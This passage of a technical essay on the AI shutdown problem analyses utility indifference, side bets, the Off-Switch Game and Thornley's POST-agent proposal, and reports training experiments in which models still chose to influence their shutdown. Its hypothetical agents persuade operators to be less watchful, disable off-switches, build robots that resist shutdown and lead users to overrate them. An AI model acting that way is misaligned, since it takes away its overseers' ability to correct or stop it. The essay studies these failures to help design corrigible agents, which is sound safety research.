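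The impossibility does not depend on C. If the courier charges no fee, NN and SN both pay 1 if Northland wins and 0 if it loses, so by the intuitive condition the agent is indifferent between them. NS and SS both pay 0 if Northland wins and 1 if it loses, so the agent is indifferent between those as well. But NS now has an expected payoff of 0.9 against 0.1 for NN, and SN has 0.9 against 0.1 for SS. The agent must therefore prefer NS to NN, be indifferent between NN and SN, prefer SN to SS, and be indifferent between SS and NS. These preferences again form a circle, using only the original four actions.

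### How a side bet gives the agent a stake

The conflict can also be derived from what a bet does to the agent. Let n be the UN it expects without a press and m the UN it expects with one, and call the difference, D = n − m, its stake in the press. Its expected UN is

(1 − p) · n + p · m = n − p · D.

For an agent that maximises this quantity, lowering the probability of a press from p to p′ is worth (p − p′) · D. If D is zero, the agent gains nothing by influencing the button. But a pure bet that wins g if the button is not pressed and loses L if it is raises D by g + L, and an agent that prices bets correctly accepts such a bet whenever the odds are good enough.

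For example, suppose the warehouse agent expects 100 units with or without a press, because other people would look after the stock if it were shut down. The probability of a press is 0.3. A trader offers it 10 units if there is no press, in return for 20 if there is one. The bet is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the agent accepts. It now expects 110 units without a press and 80 with one, which gives it a stake of 30. Suppose it can talk its operators into being less watchful, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1 and takes 2 units of effort:

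| | Leave the operators alone | Talk to the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bet | 100 | 98 |
| With the bet | 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 80 = 101 | 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 80 − 2 = 105 |

The agent had no reason to talk to them before the bet, but now it would put in up to 6 units of effort to do so. The trader could also have created the opposite incentive. If the agent pays 10 units without a press and receives 25 with one, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 and gives the agent a stake of −35. The agent would then give up to 21 units to raise the probability of a press from 0.3 to 0.9. In both cases the trader only had to offer odds slightly better than fair.

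The designer could try to cancel the stake by paying the agent p · D, as compensation for the chance of a press. If the payment is fixed at 30p, it cancels a stake of 30, but another bet can raise the stake to 60. If it keeps up with every change in D, the agent's score becomes

n − p · D + p · D = n,

which is the expected UN without a press. This is what the 2015 correction makes the agent maximise. The compensation has cancelled the incentive to influence the button, and it has also cancelled the loss that should have made the agent decline bad bets.

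In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. One result, as Thorstad restates it, is that an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press to what it expects with it. A side bet can create this preference in an agent that previously had no stake in whether the button was pressed.

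The problem also arises in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. They identify payment rules that avoid such incentives, but with n forecasters the sponsor may have to pay on the order of n times as much as under rules without this protection.

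Even a reward for honest forecasts gives the agent a reason to influence the probability of a press. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on such rewards assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Suppose the operators ask an ordinary UN-maximiser for the probability of a press, p, and use the quadratic penalty described earlier, multiplied by 100. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 100 · p · (1 − p), which is 25 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. The agent would give up as many as 16 units to move p from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, and it has no preference between the two.

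In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth left open whether a third subagent with accurate probabilities would bring back a reason to influence the button. The proof partly answers this question. If the third subagent made the whole agent price every pure bet correctly, and the whole agent's preferences were not circular, the whole agent would have to violate weak indifference in some situation.

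### A virus that removes the wish to press

The longest objection in the comments is to the sane pure bets condition. It describes an AI that uses nanomedicine to make people more intelligent, and whose utility function UN is higher the sooner this happens. The AI can run careful studies and cooperate with people, or it can release a virus that increases their intelligence but also rewrites their values, so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The probability that the shutdown button is pressed is close to zero in both cases, and the details can be arranged to make it equal. The virus works faster, so the condition requires the AI to prefer it.

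This shows that an agent can satisfy the condition and still be dangerous. A press can be equally unlikely whether people are content or the agent has changed what they want, and the condition does not distinguish between these cases. But the proof doesn't need such a broad condition. A designer could limit it to actions that affect people and the button in the same way and differ only in a side bet. The condition would then no longer cover the careful studies and the virus, but it would still cover the comparisons in the Northland problem, since NN and NS send the same courier to the same king.

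The commenter's suggestion is essentially the formula behind Taylor's die, with weights that reflect how worried the designers initially are. It would not clearly stop the virus, because the virus still makes people more intelligent sooner under do(no press). The agent would reject the virus only if US penalised it heavily enough.

### Caring about one outcome only

Another commenter suggested giving up the symmetry between the two outcomes. The agent would care only about what happens if an "on switch" is on. Between two actions that make the switch equally likely to be on, it would choose the one that does better when the switch is on. If Northland's victory is the outcome that matters, the agent would choose NN in the Northland problem and avoid the circle.

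Audere replied that this agent would bet at arbitrarily bad odds that the switch will be on. There may be no such bet in a particular situation, but the proof concerns how the same agent behaves across all situations. This didn't trouble the commenter, who didn't want an AI to make contingency plans for its own shutdown. As with the paperclip bet, this reply excuses the bad bets only when nobody will need the stakes afterwards.

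### Tossing a coin

NS and SN both have an expected payoff of 0.8, but one makes Southland the likely winner and the other Northland. A commenter pointed out that the agent could avoid taking sides by choosing between them with a fair coin. Each country then has an even chance of winning. If Northland wins, the agent's expected payoff is

(0.5 × 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.8,

and by symmetry it is also 0.8 if Southland wins. So before the toss, the agent has no stake in the war and gives up no expected payoff.

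The coin gives the agent a good option that neither condition rules out, but its preferences among the four original actions are still circular. If the coin selects NS and the agent can still change its mind, weak indifference requires it to prefer SS, and the cycle starts again. To avoid this, the agent would have to commit to the result of the toss.

The commenter also considered what would happen if the courier charged 0.01 more for SN. The expected payoff of SN would then be 0.79, and the coin would yield 0.795 on average, against 0.8 for NS. The commenter thought the agent would probably still use the coin. That would violate no condition, since the coin and NS give Northland different chances of winning, but an agent that simply maximised its expected payoff would choose NS. It is also unclear why Northland's chances should be even. If Northland had a 70% chance of winning before the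 agent did anything, an agent that wanted to leave the war alone would aim for 70%, and its designers would have to decide what counts as doing nothing.

### Shutdown as evidence

Someone else doubted that indifference is desirable at all, because a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. Thorstad develops this argument. An agent should treat a request to shut down as a credible sign that carrying on may lead to catastrophe. Many agents would then want to shut down without any special attitude to the button.

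*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a formula for the value of this evidence. A robot is unsure of the utility of its planned action, which has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If μ is positive, leaving the decision to a human changes its expected utility by

σ² · s − μ · c,

where c is the probability that the human switches it off, and s is the average rate at which the human's probability of letting it continue rises with the utility of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if something random, such as lightning, switched it off equally often. The first term is the value of the human's judgement. Suppose μ is 10 and the standard deviation is 20, and that the human switches the robot off whenever the action would do harm, which happens about 31% of the time. The first term is then about 7 and the second about 3, so the robot would give up as many as 4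 units to leave the human in charge.

If the human's judgement is this good, a robot that values its off switch seems better than an indifferent one. However, a side bet can outweigh those 4 units. Suppose the robot has accepted a bet that wins 10 without a press and loses 20 with one. At a 31% chance of a press, the bet's expected value is 6.9 − 6.2 = 0.7, so it is a good bet. Disabling the switch would guarantee the 10 units. The robot would gain 9.3 on the bet and lose 4 by ignoring the human, so it disables the switch.

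The evidence also works only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly. An agent that obeys because of what it infers from a button press depends on its entire prior distribution, its reward function, or both being correct. If the programmers made a mistake in either, the agent may decide that the people pressing the button are wrong, even though the button exists to correct such mistakes.

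### Wanting what the users want

A related view in the comments is that a corrigible agent should want to be shut down if its users want that, rather than be indifferent to shutdown. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to, because it prefers to obey. Similarly, an agent that respects human wishes could prefer to keep running but still prefer to shut down when asked.

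One reply was that such an agent still has a stake in what its users want. If it prefers to keep running, it benefits when they don't want to shut it down. It can bring this about by being helpful and letting them judge its work accurately, or by encouraging them to overestimate how helpful it is. Everyone wants the first, but respecting shutdown requests does not by itself rule out the second, because the deception happens before anyone makes a request. The respondent therefore thought the agent would also need to be indifferent to shutdown, but doubted that weak indifference was the right way to express the problem.

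Another answer is that people may not know how to make an agent want what people want. The forum post *The Shutdown Problem* calls making such an agent "Full Alignment" and argues that, because this has proved difficult so far, other routes to shutdown are worth looking for. Thorstad replies to this kind of argument that an agent that doesn't do everything people want may still care enough about their wishes to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Both claims may be true, but a designer who cannot check how much the agent cares has a reason to want a second safeguard.

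### Violations with known limits

Any solution to the shutdown problem must violate at least one of the two conditions, but Audere does not conclude that the problem is unsolvable. Audere advises designers to choose the violation deliberately. The violation should be clear and limited, and should either lead to no unsafe behaviour or lower the agent's performance only within well-defined bounds. Audere prefers this to proposing solution after solution and being surprised each time one fails a condition.

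A limit on the agent's stake in the press would be a violation of this kind. Suppose the agent refuses any bet that would take its stake above 5 units. It violates the sane pure bets condition whenever this makes it turn down a profitable bet, but it can never gain more than 5 units by changing the probability of a press, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. If the agent would always lose more than 5 units by tampering with the button, it will leave the button alone. But the limit must also cover the stake that comes from its ordinary work. An agent whose warehouse earns 100 units more when it is running than when it is off has a stake of 100 before anyone offers it a bet.

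A designer could instead keep weak indifference and limit the bad bets, for example by giving fixed weights to the worlds where the button is pressed and the worlds where it isn't. The agent would still misprice bets on the press, but the designer would know in advance the most it could lose, in expectation, for each unit it stood to gain.

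## Agents that ignore how long they will run

An agent can end up with fixed weights on pressed and unpressed worlds without any correction term. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. A *trajectory* is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent should satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which means it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths.

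Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST-agent that wants paperclips always chooses five over four if it will shut down after one step either way. But it chooses at random between making four paperclips and shutting down after one step, and making 50 and shutting down after two.

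### From trajectories to Neutrality+

Outside training, an agent rarely chooses its shutdown time directly. It chooses between lotteries over how long it will run, where each action makes some lengths more likely and others less likely. Thornley expects a competent agent to give every length some probability, whichever action it takes. If it gave a length zero probability, no evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might bet against that length at any odds. Thornley considers this incompetent, but the agent with the 2015 correction makes such bets even though its beliefs are accurate.

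Thornley also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between things it has no preference between. Someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the staff to bias the spin. Combined with POST extended to lotteries, this assumption gives a condition called *Neutrality*. Suppose two lotteries, X and Y, give some probability to exactly the same lengths. If the agent prefers X at one length and finds it at least as good at every other, it chooses X, however likely each lottery makes each length.

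For example, an agent that allows shutdown has a 0.9 probability of running for one step and making 1 paperclip, and a 0.1 probability of running for two steps and making 3. If it resists, it has a 0.1 probability of running for one step and making none, and a 0.9 probability of running for two steps and making 2. Resisting has the higher expected total, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2, but allowing shutdown makes one more paperclip at each length, so a neutral agent allows it.

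If "press" and "no press" are the two lengths, Neutrality implies Audere's weak indifference condition. Unless its preferences are circular, a neutral agent must therefore misprice some pure bets. Neutrality alone doesn't determine which ones, because a bet on shutdown is better at one length and worse at another. Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, covers these cases. For lotteries that give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y if

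Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sums run over those lengths, X_l is the lottery X given that the length is l, and u_l(X_l) is its expected utility by the utility function for that length. The agent still uses probabilities to work out what will happen at each length, but the probability of the length itself does not appear.

An agent has a separate utility function for each length of time it might run, so the designer must decide how much a unit of utility at one length is worth at another. Thornley uses a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A difference in utility at one length equals a difference at another if the agent is indifferent between an even chance of gaining the first and an even chance of gaining the second. Suppose an agent is equally likely to run for one step or two. If it is indifferent between getting a dollar only if it runs for one step and getting a dollar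 only if it runs for two, the dollar has the same weight at both lengths. To create this indifference, the designer trains the agent to choose randomly between the two options, but to choose either one reliably when that option improves. Thornley notes that the designer can also make an agent act as if one length were half as likely as another, by training it to treat $1 at the first length like 50 cents at the second.

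If UN measures outcomes at every length in the same unit, the agent therefore maximises

Σ w_l · E[UN | length l; a],

where the weights w_l come from training and we can scale them to sum to one. They are the agent's as-if probabilities. Thornley proves Neutrality+ by moving utility between lengths at these fixed rates, which leaves the agent indifferent, until one lottery is at least as good as the other at every length and Neutrality applies.

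### Bets on an early shutdown

Suppose the operators of the warehouse agent will either press its button tonight or let it run until the end of the month. Its designer gave the short run a weight of 0.1 and the long run a weight of 0.9. Someone offers it a bet that gains 1 if it runs all month and loses 8 if the operators press the button tonight. The agent values the bet at

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1,

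and accepts. If the probability of a press tonight, p, is also 0.1, this is correct. If the agent then fails an inspection and p rises to 0.6, the bet is really worth

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 8 = −4.4.

The agent may know that p is now 0.6, but it still accepts the bet because its weights haven't changed. It refuses only when the loss exceeds 9, so by the earlier loss formula, its expected loss at p = 0.6 is at most 5 per unit of possible gain.

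When the weights match the true probabilities, the agent prices every pure bet correctly, because the sum is then the ordinary expectation of UN. This includes bets on the causes of a press, which the agent that reasons by intervention misprices, and contracts that depend on the agent's later work, which the agent with compensation at the switch misprices. But UN must count what happens after the shutdown. Thornley's examples mostly record what the agent earns while it is running. If UN counted only those earnings, a penalty due the day after shutdown would not deter the agent.

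The limit on losses is weaker when there are many possible lengths. If an agent could shut down after any of 1,000 steps and gave each length the same weight, it would risk up to 999 to gain 1 on a bet that it won't shut down after the seventh step. If there were an even chance that its operators would shut it down then, its expected loss on the largest such bet would be 499. Thornley says a careful choice of scales can extend Neutrality+ to infinitely many lengths. The weights would then have to shrink towards zero to have a finite sum, so no single limit would cover bets on every length.

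Thornley claims that neutral agents have two advantages over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which act as if they will certainly not be shut down. One is that neutral agents avoid making long-term investments when a shutdown will almost certainly come first, while Armstrong's and Holtman's agents make them anyway. But a neutral agent can make these investments too. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can take $1 now, or wait and get $3 later if it is still running. If the agent gives early shutdown a weight of 0.1, it values waiting at 0.9 × $3 = $2.70, so it waits. It would still wait if the probability of early shutdown were 0.99, when the expected value of waiting is 3 cents. The designer can prevent this only by giving early shutdown a weight above two thirds, which would make the agent too cautious when shutdown is unlikely.

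The other advantage is that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. A neutral agent would spend resources on a safeguard that made its shutdown less damaging, if UN included the damage, but not on repairing a broken button, because that would only make an early shutdown more likely.

### Work or steal

An agent's expected losses can be arbitrarily large when its choice changes how long it runs. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99% chance of running for another step, in which it earns $100. If it steals, that chance is 1%. Working is worth $1 + 0.99 × $100 = $100 in expectation, and stealing is worth $2 + 0.01 × $100 = $3. But however long the agent runs, stealing pays $1 more, so it steals whatever weights it gives to the different lengths. It gives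 up $97 in expectation, and would give up almost $980,000 if the next step paid $1 million.

Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts it as a disadvantage, but argues that any agent short of full alignment will sometimes make choices people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down and then retrain it. If training makes the agent value the stolen $2 at nothing, working is better than stealing at both run lengths, so the agent chooses to work.

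Retraining helps in this case because people object to theft itself. It helps less with the warehouse agent's bet, which was good before the inspection and bad afterwards. Operators could change the weights, but they would have to do it again whenever p changed. Shutting the agent down also doesn't undo a loss it has already caused, and a bet against shutdown takes effect when the agent is shut down.

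### When length depends on a lottery

The agent also gains by tying how long it runs to a lottery. If a device shuts it down early unless its ticket wins, the agent acts as if the ticket's chance of winning were the weight on the longer run, as the earlier designs with fixed weights do. The distortion grows with the number of possible run lengths. If the device shuts the agent down at once after a losing draw, every run longer than the shortest contains a win, so with 1,000 equally weighted lengths the agent acts as if it had a 99.9% chance of winning.

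Thornley works through a milder case, adapted from the coin and the arm. The agent has $2 before a coin decides its prospects. After one result, it earns nothing more and shuts down a step later. After the other, it could earn another $3 in that step, but its operators will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists this shutdown:

| | Leave things alone | Build the robot |
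|---|---|---|
| Long run, nothing more earned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short run | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Long run, another $3 earned | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected total given a short run | $2 | $2 |
| Expected total given a long run | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The first three rows are probabilities. The robot raises the expected total given a long run and doesn't change the expected total given a short run, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

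Thornley doubts this will cause much trouble. The agent has to commit before it knows the result, because afterwards Neutrality prevents it from using resources to resist. Commitments also take resources. With equal weights, the robot is worth 0.5 × 0.83, or about 42 cents, so the agent won't build one that costs $1. But this depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were $30 instead of $3, the robot would be worth more than $4 and the agent would build it.

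Thornley argues that if commitments are cheap enough, the agent will make them in the cheapest way, which will probably be easy to notice. It would choose an obvious robot for 50 cents over a hidden one for $1, even if the obvious one gave it a 99% chance of immediate shutdown. Failing that, Thornley expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down at once after all but the very best news, and considers this fairly benign. Such an agent is much safer than one that resists shutdown, but it is using the lottery device again and would hardly ever finish its work.

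The agent can also treat its own survival as good news without building anything. Suppose that if it resisted shutdown, it would make no paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, because surviving would show that it was powerful. If it allowed shutdown, it would make 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one. An agent that weights the two run lengths equally would resist, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's figures, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

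### What training has achieved

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards POST in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward for a given length falls the more often it has already chosen that length. It therefore does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can at each one. Two scores measure this:

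neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) · E[C | L = l] / C_max(l)

Here L is the length of the run, C is the value of the coins collected, and C_max(l) is the highest expected value of C that any policy can achieve at length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

In grids they had not seen before, agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The new-reward agents also scored higher on usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary-reward agents. They chose at random between run lengths that they could pick outright. This is evidence of POST, but Neutrality+ concerns choices in which the agent can only change the odds of each length.

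The team came closer to testing this in October 2026. It reran its language-model experiments because the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. It trained four open models on choices between guaranteed lengths, then gave them choices between lotteries. In one lottery, a model writing a case brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. The model can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline it.

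The trained models still chose to influence their shutdown in 66% to 93% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 86% to 98% after ordinary training. When the expected gain was small, they did so in 45% to 73% of answers, compared with 71% to 93% after ordinary training. The training made the models less responsive to shutdown probabilities, but they were still far from ignoring them. Every test offered a way to change these probabilities, so none measured the odds at which a model would bet on a shutdown it could not influence.

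### The tax dodger in the gridworld

Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful because they can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. They would behave like a person who is certain they can't influence when they will die. Such a person would still invest for the future if death seemed unlikely to come soon, and still look both ways before crossing the road. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so an accident doesn't count as shutdown. In one example, a robot is certain to be shut down at the fifth step. It can wait and earn 3, or cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of earning 4 or being hit and earning 0. It waits, because crossing at once earns only 2 on average.

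Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral and useful in Cullen and colleagues' sense reasons like the tax dodger in the previous section. It does as well as it can at each run length but ignores that it could make its run longer. In Thorstad's gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can reach one coin in the short run and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, yet still gets a perfect usefulness score. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent 50.5 on average, and the gap would keep growing without limit as the number of coins in the long run increased.

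Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from everyday usefulness. They don't score agents by expected coins because an agent that maximised expected coins would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley also answers a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because the money is wasted whether or not the windscreen gets smashed. Refusing is a mistake because the owner prefers an intact windscreen. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thorstad's objection, however, concerns how well the agent performs by its users' standards, and users may well prefer the long run.

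The random choice itself matters less outside training, where Thornley expects agents to face lotteries over the same lengths and to choose between them reliably. But the loss remains. Suppose that the long run has a 1% chance if the agent leaves the button alone and a 99% chance if it presses it, and that pressing takes time worth one coin. With 1 coin available in the short run and 100 in the long one, leaving the button alone is worth

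0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99,

and pressing it is worth

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.

The neutral agent always leaves it alone. Operators who want the other coins can avoid this loss by setting a longer run themselves, which keeps the shutdown decision with them. That doesn't help with the agent that steals $2, because those operators already wanted a long run and the theft gave them a reason to end it.
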